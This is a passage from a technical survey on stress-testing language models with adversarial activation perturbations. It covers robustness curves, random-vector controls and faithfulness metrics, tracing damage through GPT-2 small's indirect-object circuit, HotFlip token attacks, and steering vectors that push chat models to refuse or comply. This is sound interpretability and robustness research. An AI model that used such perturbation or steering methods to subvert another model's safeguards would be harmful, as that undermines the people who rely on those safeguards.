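Curves for different models often cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked defended image classifiers at different budgets, and 17 of those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, moved at least five places. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) also recommends curves because choosing a single threshold can heavily bias a comparison. Activation plateaus make this bias worse in language models, because the same circuit appears robust at a budget just inside the plateau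 and fragile at one just outside it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises extending the curve to larger perturbations until the attack succeeds on every input, since an attack that fails with no limit on size probably contains a mistake. This works for per-prompt perturbations, but a shared one may never reach 100%. A very large shared vector tends to overwhelm the prompt's effect on the output, so the model ranks the same name higher on every prompt. If the test set balances the names, that name is the correct answer on about half the prompts, and the attack would fail on those.

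Scionis and colleagues stress that measured curves tend to overstate robustness, because a search may miss the smallest perturbation that succeeds. For per-prompt attacks, the true success rate cannot fall as the budget ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. If the measured rate falls, the search missed successful perturbations at the larger budget.

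The smallest budget that causes failure also depends on how failure is defined. A change of answer is a natural definition, but experiments that measure a continuous response require a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried the same threshold for all directions, but some never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. They settled on a separate threshold for each pair of directions, equal to half the maximum response of the less responsive one.

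### Spread over prompts and seeds

An average conceals how much the performance loss varies across prompts, so a report should also give the median, the quartiles and the worst prompts. Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails on two of ten prompts, its failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%.

Prompts made from the same template or question are not independent. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues observed 37 failures from only 32 rewordings of 23 questions. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole questions with all their variants. They also put the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings, 28 caused an error in only one order and none did so in all four, so a result from one prompt format may not hold for another.

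Random seeds affect both the starting points of the search and the random control vectors, so results vary between seeds as well as between prompts. Pooling the two kinds of variation would make it impossible to tell an unreliable search from a task with a few fragile prompts.

Comparing two perturbations on the same prompts removes much of the noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the size of the response varied widely from prompt to prompt, but in much the same way for every direction, so they compared directions within each prompt. At every angle, the response was stronger for a candidate feature direction than for random ones on at least 63% of prompts.

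### Controls for general breakdown

The basic control is a random vector of the same length at the same layer and positions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, which studied a system of four language-model agents that pass each other internal activations instead of text. They perturbed either an agent's own activations or the messages between agents, and tested the system on school mathematics problems. In each of 36 settings, they compared the chosen perturbation with three random vectors of the same length at the same location. Accuracy averaged 0.779 with the chosen perturbations and 0.906 with the random ones, and the chosen perturbation gave lower accuracy in 34 settings.

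The average with random vectors is higher than the 0.870 reported for the unperturbed system, perhaps because the two figures come from different sets of problems. The comparison with random vectors is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with the unperturbed system.

In one setting, accuracy was 0.593 under the chosen perturbation and averaged 0.605 under three random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.464. A spread that wide means that one random vector removed most of the accuracy and the other two had little effect. An experimenter who drew only one random vector could have concluded either that the chosen direction was special or that any direction would lower accuracy, depending on the draw.

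Wang, Huang and colleagues also checked that the system was still producing proper answers by counting responses with no answer to extract and degenerate responses, such as empty text or long runs of underscores. For the mathematics problems, they chose their main results from runs with at most 2% of each kind. Perturbing one agent lowered accuracy by 66.6 percentage points at strength 1, 5.7 at strength 4 and 40.1 at strength 8. They reported the 17.7-point fall at strength 5 as their main result for that agent, presumably because the runs with larger falls failed these checks.

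Wang, Huang and colleagues also used the stricter control of vectors from unrelated activations, which they built from differences between undisturbed runs. In all 18 comparisons, the chosen perturbations of messages lowered accuracy more than these control vectors did, by 3.5 to 50.4 points.

Hu and colleagues used a similar control when repairing errors in Qwen3-32B. Adding the difference between the original and reworded questions' activations at one late attention layer restored the correct answer in 16 of 37 failures. Differences from other questions with the same correct letter did so in 10 of 148 attempts, and random vectors in none of 148. The few successes with other questions suggest that a general shift towards the correct letter explains a small part of the effect, which a comparison with random vectors alone would have missed.

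These controls show that the direction matters, but experimenters have to apply the same perturbation to other tasks to learn whether the damage is limited to one. Wang, Huang and colleagues chose message perturbations on mathematics problems, and one of these lowered accuracy there from 0.870 to 0.434. The same perturbation, unadjusted, also lowered accuracy on science questions from 0.910 to 0.416 and on programming problems from 0.604 to 0.128. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the vector carries information that applies across tasks. General damage to the system's reasoning would explain the results just as well, even though random vectors did far less harm.

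Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, report a much more specific effect. They gave Gemma-2 9B examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, from which the model learned to add one to each sum, with 86% accuracy. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs from prompts showing ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The model could still add, so the six heads were specific to the extra step. Looking at a model's wrong answers is an easy way to check how specific a perturbation's effect is.

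The broadest control is perplexity on ordinary text, which is e raised to the average of −log p(actual next token). A rise of 0.02 nats in that average increases perplexity by about 2%, while Elimadi's ten-step attack on the standard copy of GPT-2 small multiplied perplexity by about 5. Ordinary text has no "second mention of the repeated name" to perturb, so the experimenter can add a shared vector at random positions and score the predictions from there onwards. Because perplexity averages over many kinds of token, it could stay almost the same while a related skill, such as choosing the right pronoun, fails completely, so it works best alongside tests on a few related tasks.

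### Loss of performance and loss of faithfulness

A loss of performance means that the model does the task worse than before. A loss of faithfulness means that a proposed circuit no longer behaves like the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference.

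An attack can affect the full model's task performance without affecting the circuit's, or the reverse. For example, if the clean logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and 3.1 in the circuit, adding the same perturbation to both might change only one of these values.

| Full model | Circuit alone | Performance | Faithfulness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.1 | lost | kept | the attack works through the circuit |
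| 3.4 | −1.0 | kept | lost | parts outside the circuit compensate |
| −1.0 | 3.0 | lost | lost | the attack works through parts outside the circuit |

The ratio f is a poor measure under attack because a successful attack can bring the full model's logit difference close to that of the fully ablated model, which makes its denominator almost zero. The gap between the model and the circuit, m(N) − m(C), avoids this problem.

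Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs the task and for how closely it matches the model. The two differ when some heads work against the correct answer, as the negative name movers do. Suppose the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, helpful heads add 6, and negative heads subtract 2.5, so the full model has a difference of 3.5. A circuit containing only the helpful heads has a difference of 6, so f is 1.71 and the circuit outperforms the full model. A circuit with just enough helpful heads to reach 3.5 has a perfect f of 1, although it leaves out all the negative heads and some of the helpful ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

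Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, each computed over circuits of increasing size, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) gives a higher score as f rises, even above 1, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. An adversarial test of a circuit also aims to explain the whole algorithm, so a circuit that keeps answering correctly when the full model fails should count as a bad match.

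Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 small well on average but not on many individual prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and percentiles of faithfulness are one way to do so.

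## Tracing the damage through the circuit

After a perturbation makes the model fail at a task, the next step is to find the heads and MLPs responsible. Almost every activation after the perturbed layer changes at least slightly, but most of these changes do no harm. The experimenter therefore has to undo the changes one at a time to see which ones matter, then reproduce only those.

### The procedure

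1. Run the model on each test prompt with and without δ. Save every attention pattern, head output and MLP output from both runs, along with the logit difference.
2. Compare the two runs head by head: where the head attends, and how its output has changed.
3. Repeat the perturbed run, each time restoring one component's output to its clean value. Measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Restore components in pairs, and restore single connections between components.
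5. Run the model without δ and insert only the suspected change, such as one head's perturbed attention pattern. Check whether the task fails in the same way.

Damage is easier to trace when the activations are perturbed than when the text is altered. The clean and perturbed runs use the same tokens, so their positions line up exactly, and everything before the perturbed layer is identical. An attack at the entrance to layer 6 of GPT-2 small leaves 72 attention heads and 6 MLPs to examine.

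In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used this set-up to study steering vectors that make chat models refuse or comply with requests. They patched activations between steered and unsteered runs on the same text. An adversarial δ could replace the steering vector without any other change to the method.

### Comparing the runs

Attention patterns are the easiest to compare. On the indirect-object task, the experimenter can check whether name mover head 9.9 still attends to "Mary" from the final "to". For longer texts, it helps to summarise each pattern in one number, such as its entropy, which rises as a head spreads its attention over more tokens.

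A perturbation can change a head a lot without that head mattering to the failure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages with random ones. For each of GPT-2's 144 heads, they measured the change in attention entropy and the benefit of restoring the head's clean output. Heads with a stronger tendency towards induction showed larger rises in entropy (a correlation of 0.571), but restoring them did not help more (−0.153). Restoring a head helped more if it had a stronger tendency to copy the token it attended to (0.736), though this tendency was only weakly correlated with the rise in entropy (0.134). Ranking heads by their change in entropy would therefore have been a poor way to choose which to restore.

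Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. A shared perturbation starts as the same shift everywhere, but later layers transform it differently at different tokens. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tracked such shifts in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One layer after they added a vector, the shift at a typical token had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. For vectors added in the first few layers, the similarity fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 in most later layers. Comparing the runs prompt by prompt before averaging is safer.

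### Why direct logit attribution misleads

A common shortcut for estimating each head's share of the damage is to compute its direct logit attribution in both runs and subtract. Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the difference between the unembedding vectors of the right and wrong answers. Because this calculation skips all the later layers, it assigns almost nothing to a head that acts mainly through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads do, and it counts output that later parts of the model erase.

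Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a four-layer transformer. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 together removed about 90% of what one layer-0 head had written to the residual stream. To check that the layer-2 heads were responding to this head, the researchers excluded its output from their value inputs. With that change, 91% of the output remained in the residual stream after the layer-2 heads had run, compared with 12% normally.

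They then looked for prompts on which attribution would overstate the layer-0 head's contribution. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution suggested that the head pushed the model towards "bottom" over "top". When the researchers gave the head input from 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose between the words. The same test sharply changed the contributions of four other heads with high attribution scores.

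An attack could make attribution misleading in the same way. Suppose a perturbation changes an early head's direct contribution from 1.5 to −0.5, and later heads erase 90% of what that head writes. Attribution then shows a loss of 2.0 from the early head and a gain of 1.8 from the erasing heads, although the net loss is only 0.2. Janiak, Rager and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which includes indirect effects.

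Their measure of erasure can also follow the perturbation itself. If x and x′ are the clean and perturbed residual streams at a later layer, the share of δ still present is

(x′ − x) · δ / ‖δ‖²

This value is 1 just after the experimenter adds δ. If it later falls to near 0, the model has removed δ from the stream, but earlier components may already have read it and passed on the damage.

### Restoring one component

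Let D be the clean logit difference, D′ the perturbed one, and D_r the value after restoring a component in the perturbed run. Then

recovery = (D_r − D′) / (D − D′)

Recovery is 0 if the restoration does nothing and 1 if it repairs all the damage. Suppose D is 3.5, D′ is −1.0, and restoring one head raises the logit difference to 0.8. The recovery is 1.8/4.5, or 40%, even though the model again prefers the right name. Recovery can also be negative. For example, restoring a negative name mover that the perturbation had weakened would lower the correct answer's score further. Chan and colleagues use the same formula with the loss on ordinary text in place of the logit difference.

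Restoring the whole residual stream at the perturbed layer and positions always gives a recovery of 1, because it removes δ. Restoring individual heads and MLPs is more informative.

High recovery shows that the damage passes through a component, but the component itself may be working normally. If the S-inhibition heads send a false signal, name mover 9.9 will attend to "John" and copy it, as it should given that signal. Restoring 9.9's clean output would still repair much of the answer. The experimenter therefore has to work backwards to the earliest components with high recovery.

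Low recovery is harder to interpret. As with any denoising, restoring one head achieves little when the answer needs two. The model may also read the damaged information again from somewhere else. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers. Replacing the final token's state at one layer with its state from the correct prompt achieved less than 2% of the improvement they got by replacing it at that layer and every later one. This is probably because later layers kept reading the shuffled examples from the other positions. An attack that perturbs every position could make single restorations ineffective in the same way.

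### Restoring pairs and paths

For two components A and B, the useful quantity is how far their joint recovery differs from the sum of their separate recoveries:

interaction = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B)

If restoring each head alone recovers 5% and restoring the pair recovers 80%, the interaction is +70 percentage points, and the answer needs both heads intact. If each recovers 60% and the pair recovers 65%, the interaction is −55 points. One explanation is that one head feeds the other, so restoring the first already repairs the second. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 runs per prompt, but testing only the pairs within the 26-head indirect-object circuit would take 325.

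Restoring a path tests a single connection. To test the connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, the experimenter takes the perturbed residual stream entering layer 9, subtracts 8.6's perturbed output and adds its clean output. Only 9.9's query uses this corrected stream. If the answer recovers, the damage travels along that connection.

Larger models have too many connections to test one by one. Cheng and colleagues estimate the effect of each with gradients. Let u and u′ be an earlier component's clean and perturbed outputs, v a later component's input, and m the logit difference. With δ in place of their steering vector, the estimated effect of the connection is

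(u′ − u) · (1/T) Σ_i ∂m/∂v, with the i-th gradient measured at h + (i/T)δ

With T = 10, the gradient is averaged over ten strengths of the perturbation. Averaging matters if the model is on an activation plateau, where the gradient at any one strength may give a poor estimate of the whole change.

In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. The remaining connections alone reproduced almost none of it. Steering vectors from three different methods pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Two dissimilar adversarial perturbations might likewise disrupt a task through largely the same connections.

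Even similar tasks can differ in how concentrated the route is. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a puzzle's state and write it down after each move. They edited the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written text. In one version of the puzzle, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In another version, with different rules for combining moves, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 69%.

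### Inserting the suspected change

Restoration works inside a run that still contains all the other damage. The final step reverses the test by starting from a clean run and inserting only the suspected change. If D_i is the resulting logit difference, the share of the damage it reproduces is

(D − D_i) / (D − D′)

A high share means this change is enough to cause most of the failure. If restoring a head repairs the answer but inserting its perturbed output has little effect, the head's change probably does harm only in combination with other changes.

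An inserted change may also push the model towards a particular word without altering the state the circuit works from. In the puzzle experiment, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was computing with the edited state rather than being pushed towards one word.

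The equivalent check for the indirect-object task is to change the names. A perturbation that misdirects the circuit should make the model predict whichever name is repeated, while one that simply promotes "John" will still promote that name after the change.

### The routes an added vector can take

| Route | What the perturbation changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | where heads look | fix all attention patterns at their clean values and see how much damage disappears |
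| Values | what heads copy | add δ only to the heads' value inputs |
| MLPs | what the model computes at each position | restore the MLP outputs |
| Straight to the output | the scores of the answers | hold every later head and MLP at its clean output |

The direct route is the simplest to calculate. If every later component produces its clean output, the final residual stream is its clean value plus δ. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit difference then changes by (w_Mary − w_John)·δ, where w_Mary and w_John are the unembedding vectors of the two names. This applies only to a perturbation at the final position.

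For attention, let r_q and r_k be the changes in a head's queries and keys when the same vector is added at every position of its input. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that the score between positions i and j becomes

s_ij + (q_i · r_k + r_q · k_j + r_q · r_k) / √d

where d is the head's dimension. The softmax depends only on differences between the scores for different j. The first and third added terms are the same for every j, so they cancel, and only r_q · k_j can move attention. Adding one vector to all the keys therefore has no effect on where a head looks. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar proof. Adding one vector to all the values shifts the head's output by exactly that vector, since the attention weights sum to one.

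A modest change to a query can change which token a head attends to most. Suppose a name mover head attends only to "Mary" and "John", with scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the perturbed query lowers the score for "Mary" by 3 relative to "John", the weights become 0.27 and 0.73.

The cancellation for keys fails when an attack perturbs only some positions. A vector added at the second "John" changes only that token's key, so it can increase or decrease the attention that token receives. Its effect through the values is also smaller, because the head multiplies it by the attention weight on that one token. Even a vector added at every position stops being uniform after normalisation and a few layers.

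Studies of steering differ on which route matters most. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention patterns at their unsteered values, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its performance on average across three models. The most important connections mostly led to values, MLPs or the output, and almost never to queries or keys.

Sinii and colleagues found a similar result with vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. A vector at the last layer can affect only the output. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, largely by promoting "To" as the first word. Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three-quarters of that gain.

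When the vector was added one layer earlier, it passed through a single block of attention and MLP. Skipping the attention kept more than half of the gain. Adding the vector only to the value input of one head produced the full gain, but adding it to any single query or key input made little difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

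Luo and colleagues added steering vectors for power-seeking to the queries of Llama 3.1 8B and tested the steered model on 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, and in 11% of its answers the model wrongly claimed that the problem left out necessary information. For example, one problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15, but the model replied that the cost was not provided.

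To test whether lost attention caused this kind of damage, they split a truthfulness steering vector into two parts. One part tended to move attention away from the tokens a head normally relies on, while the other mostly left it there. They applied each part to the 20% of heads most prone to such shifts. In the table, general accuracy is the average on HellaSwag and the mathematics problems, and the last column shows how often these heads moved at least a tenth of their total attention away from the important tokens.

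| Vector added to the queries | General accuracy | Truthfulness score | Large loss of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9 | 46.1 | – |
| whole vector | 43.8 | 54.5 | 48.2% |
| part that mostly preserves attention | 66.9 | 53.5 | 11.8% |
| part that moves attention away | 54.5 | 47.8 | 33.4% |
| the same part, scaled to the length of the preserving part | 28.2 | 52.3 | 56.5% |

At equal length, the part that moves attention away did far more damage. This is good evidence that misplaced attention can break a task, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Luo and colleagues changed only the queries, so within the perturbed heads the vector could act only by changing attention. They leave perturbations of the residual stream to future work. Cheng and colleagues steered the residual stream, but they measured how well the vector produced a chosen behaviour, which may depend on a different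 path through the model than accidental damage does.

On the indirect-object task, the model's choice of name depends largely on where the name-mover heads attend, so an optimised perturbation would probably act through queries and keys more than refusal steering does. Freezing the attention patterns would test this.

### Tracing damage from altered text

Three studies traced failures to parts of a model after changing its input text. None of them perturbed the internal activations.

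*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should predict "O". In patching experiments, heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 mattered most. They appear to attend to the third word and copy its first letter. Head 9.9 is also a name mover in the indirect-object circuit, and 10.10 is a backup name mover there.

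The researchers then used gradients to search for third words that would make the model fail. The search moved a word's embedding in a harmful direction, but always tested the model on the nearest real noun. Among 1,000 successful attacks, words beginning with A were about six times as common as in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times as common. This may partly reflect which nouns the search tends to reach. Measuring the error rate for every noun beginning with each letter would separate the effect of the search from the model's weaknesses.

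On the failures for A and S, head 10.10 pushed most strongly towards a wrong answer, usually "Q". García-Carrasco and colleagues located this damage only by direct logit attribution. Head 10.10 is near the end of the model, so fewer components can erase its output than in the four-layer example. But the researchers did not restore the head on the adversarial prompts, so it is unclear whether repairing it would correct the answers.

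Chan and colleagues compared harmful token changes with random ones at the same positions. For the attack, a version of HotFlip, they chose positions at random, used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and kept the one that raised the loss most. With up to 30% of tokens changed, the attack raised GPT-2's loss from 3.92 to 11.03, while random replacements raised it to 8.52. The attack also did more damage than random replacements in the three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. Because the positions were the same, the difference must come from the choice of tokens.

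Their results on copying heads come from a separate experiment, which restored heads only after random replacement or shuffling. The link between copying and recovery remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its OV matrix, with correlations of 0.733 for replacement and 0.505 for shuffling. They caution that copying may not be the cause, since these heads could have more influence in general. The experiment also doesn't show which heads the gradient-based attack damaged.

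In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made harmless changes to 677 school mathematics problems, such as swapping names or writing "$5" as "5 dollars", and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. For 60 failures in each model, they replaced the states at the tokens that differed with the states from the original problem, one layer at a time. They also tried zeroing the output of one MLP, and adding the average difference between the original and altered problems' states as a steering vector.

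| Model | Correct answers that became wrong | Fixed by restoring one layer | Fixed by zeroing one MLP | Fixed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 27 of 222 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 16 of 305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 | 14 of 195 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama but spread out in Mistral and Qwen. The steering results are consistent with this, although steering fixed only 12% of failures even in Llama. The Qwen results are harder to explain, because restoring clean states fixed no failures but deleting an MLP's output fixed almost half. One possible reason is that "$5" and "5 dollars" place the number at different token positions, which makes it difficult to match states between runs. Trying the deletion at each of the 28 layers also gives 28 chances to produce the right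 answer, whether or not the deleted layer caused the error.

### What carries over to perturbed activations

The recovery formula applies unchanged to perturbed activations, and there is no need to match positions. The direct equivalent of the control used by Chan and colleagues is to trace a random vector of the same length at the same positions. Heads that change equally under the adversarial and random vectors are probably responding to disturbance in general.

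These weak points may not carry over to activation perturbations, because a perturbation at layer 6 doesn't affect any earlier head and can produce states that no text could. We therefore cannot use head 10.10's errors on words beginning with A and S to predict how it would respond to a vector added to its input.

These studies also do not test whether optimised perturbations cause localised or widespread damage. García-Carrasco and colleagues optimised their attacks but did not restore components afterwards, and Chan and colleagues restored heads only after random changes. The rewordings in *Fragile Reasoning* were not optimised.

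The steering studies do change activations, but they use vectors chosen to produce a behaviour, and these vectors are often very long. Those that Shih and colleagues tested on the shuffled examples were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect almost disappeared.

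## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as a worked case

Experimenters have perturbed GPT-2 small's activations in two ways to make it choose the wrong name. In the first, they find a signal that the indirect-object circuit appears to use, reverse it, and check that the later heads respond as expected. In the second, they use an optimiser to find any vector that makes the model fail, then explain the result afterwards. The evidence for the first, targeted method is much better, and it helps in interpreting the optimised attack.

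### Reversing the position signal

When Mary and John go to the store and John gives something away, the names appear in the order Mary, John, John. If we label the right answer (Mary) A and the repeated name (John) B, this is an ABB prompt. If the sentence opens with "John and Mary" instead, it is a BAB prompt, and A is still the right answer. In *Intervening in the Residual Stream*, a post on the LessWrong forum, MadHatter (2023) looked for where GPT-2 small represents which of the two patterns a prompt follows.

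MadHatter put a random sentence of web text, without names, in front of each prompt. This did not hurt the model's performance, but it made some variables, such as the position of the indirect object, harder to read from the activations. The difference between the ABB and BAB patterns remained clear. From the middle of layer 5 until about layer 8, it was the largest source of variation between activations at the second mention of the repeated name, and a logistic regression classifier could tell the patterns apart almost perfectly.

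A model may not use all the information a classifier can read from it. *Detection Without Suppression* follows Pythia-160M through training, and at one stage a classifier detected the repeated name with 99% accuracy while the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. The classifier reached about 89% accuracy even on a randomly initialised model. MadHatter therefore had to change the signal and check whether the model's answer changed.

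Let x₀ be the original activation, Σ the covariance of the activations, and w·x + b the classifier's log-odds in favour of the false pattern. MadHatter looked for the activation x that minimises

(x − x₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x₀), subject to w·x + b ≥ log α

This measure of size makes it cheap to move in directions where real activations vary a lot, which helps to keep the result realistic. The threshold α made the classifier at least as sure of the false pattern as it had been of the true one, with minimum odds of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Because there are only two patterns, the solution has a simple form:

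x = x₀ + Σw · (log α − w·x₀ − b) / (wᵀΣw)

Every activation moves along the same line, but activations from ABB and BAB prompts move in opposite directions, so the change is not a shared perturbation. It is also not adversarial in the strict sense, because the classifier determines the direction without using the model's loss.

MadHatter made the change in the middle of layer 6, after the heads that detect the repeated name and before the S-inhibition heads. Most answers flipped, so that ABBA became ABBB and BABA became BABB. As a control, MadHatter used the same method to set the signal to its true value, and the logit difference hardly changed.

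The later heads also behaved as expected from the circuit. The output of the S-inhibition heads almost always carried the false pattern, and the name movers shifted their attention from the indirect object to the first mention of the repeated name. The backup name movers were less consistent. As a further test, MadHatter proposed restoring the name movers' attention patterns during the intervention. If the right answers returned, the damage would have to pass mainly through those patterns.

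### The same signal after the S-inhibition heads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested the position signal further along, at the final "to" after layer 8. They paired each prompt with a twin in which the first two names were in the opposite order, and optimised a unit vector v for the replacement

h′ = h + (v·h_twin − v·h) v

This copies a single number from the twin and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They tested v on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used to find it. For comparison, they replaced v with the gradient of the name movers' attention scores and, in a separate test, replaced whole activations.

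| What they replaced | Average fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient of the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual stream at "to" | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised direction inside the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| All hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average. The optimised direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, so it very probably carries the circuit's own signal. Changing the text was much less effective. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on only 23% of prompts.

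Replacing the whole residual stream did not flip every answer, probably because the twin still repeats the same name. Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference after they changed the S-inhibition heads' output was approximately

2.31 P + 0.99 T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the heads carry the correct repeated name, 0 if they carry an unrelated name and −1 if they carry the other name. Reversing only the position signal gives about −1.3, close enough to zero that the model still answers many individual prompts correctly.

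The MLP results show that optimised directions can be misleading. Replacing all the MLP's hidden activations slightly helped the model, yet patching along one direction among them removed almost half of the logit difference. This direction combined a part that differs between the twins but has no effect on the MLP's output with a part that affects the output but is normally almost inactive. Patching along it activated the second part and produced a signal that is not normally in the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part with no effect on the output, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. The corresponding test on the residual-stream direction still showed a 127.5% reduction.

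### NeuroTrace

In *NeuroTrace* (2025), the developer Daniele Cangi tried the more general attack, training a single 768-dimensional vector to make the logit difference strongly negative and adding it on every prompt. Cangi started at layer 10 and then trained a vector for each layer in turn.

| Layer | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | falls by about 97 percentage points, to almost zero |
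| 8 to 10 | large falls, but smaller in later layers |
| 11 | almost none |

This demonstration is the work of one developer, Cangi, whose post on the Hugging Face forum links to a GitHub repository with the code and trained vectors. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Makelov and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the position signal, but they did not test Cangi's vectors or the pattern across layers.

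Cangi's figures for accuracy under attack also vary. One passage reports a fall from about 97% to about 36%, another reports a fall to only 47.6%, and a third, mainly about difficult prompts, gives about 43%. The passages may describe different test sets or different vectors. A model choosing at random between two names would be right half the time, so 47.6% would mean that the attack had made the model's choice uninformative, while 36% would mean that it had started to reverse the choice.

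A bigger problem is that Cangi calls the attack vectors small without reporting their length or any results for random vectors of the same length. The near-total failure in early layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is fragile.

Cangi does give the length of a second vector, about 112 units, which was trained to repair the task and raised accuracy under attack to about 98%. But adding it while the model read ordinary Wikipedia text raised perplexity from about 72 to 145. A vector limited to a length of 25 only partly repaired the task. Cangi avoided the rise in perplexity by adding a classifier that turns the repair off outside the indirect-object task. Cangi gives no perplexity figure for the attack vector.

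Cangi compares the repair vector's length of 112 with a typical activation length of 25 to 30. That range is hard to reconcile with Lee and Heimersheim's measurements, which put the mean distance between activations entering layer 6 at about 82. Two vectors cannot be further apart than the sum of their lengths, so the average length there must be at least 41. Cangi may have measured activations after layer normalisation, which gives a vector of 768 entries a length of about 27.7 before the model applies its learned scaling. If so, the repair vector was less extreme than the comparison suggests.

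### What thousands of SAE directions mean

Cangi trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 6,144 features for each layer and used it to split the attack vector into those features. The top 100 features reproduced only a small part of the damage, and reproducing all of it took thousands. Cangi concluded that the task depends on dense directions that do not reduce to a few SAE features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports part of this conclusion. It edited five SAE features to match a prompt with a different answer. The edits changed GPT-2's answer on 0.4% to 12% of indirect-object prompts, depending on the set-up.

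A vector that needs thousands of sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions to describe it may still act on a simple signal. Makelov and colleagues flipped three-quarters of the answers by changing activations along one direction, and an SAE could make that direction look complicated too. SAEs are trained on whole activations, so they may describe a perturbation badly. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that subtracting one set of activations from another removes components that real activations normally share, and that rescaling the resulting vector does not restore them. A safer method is to encode the clean and perturbed activations separately and compare their features.

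### Why a shared vector may fail at the last layer

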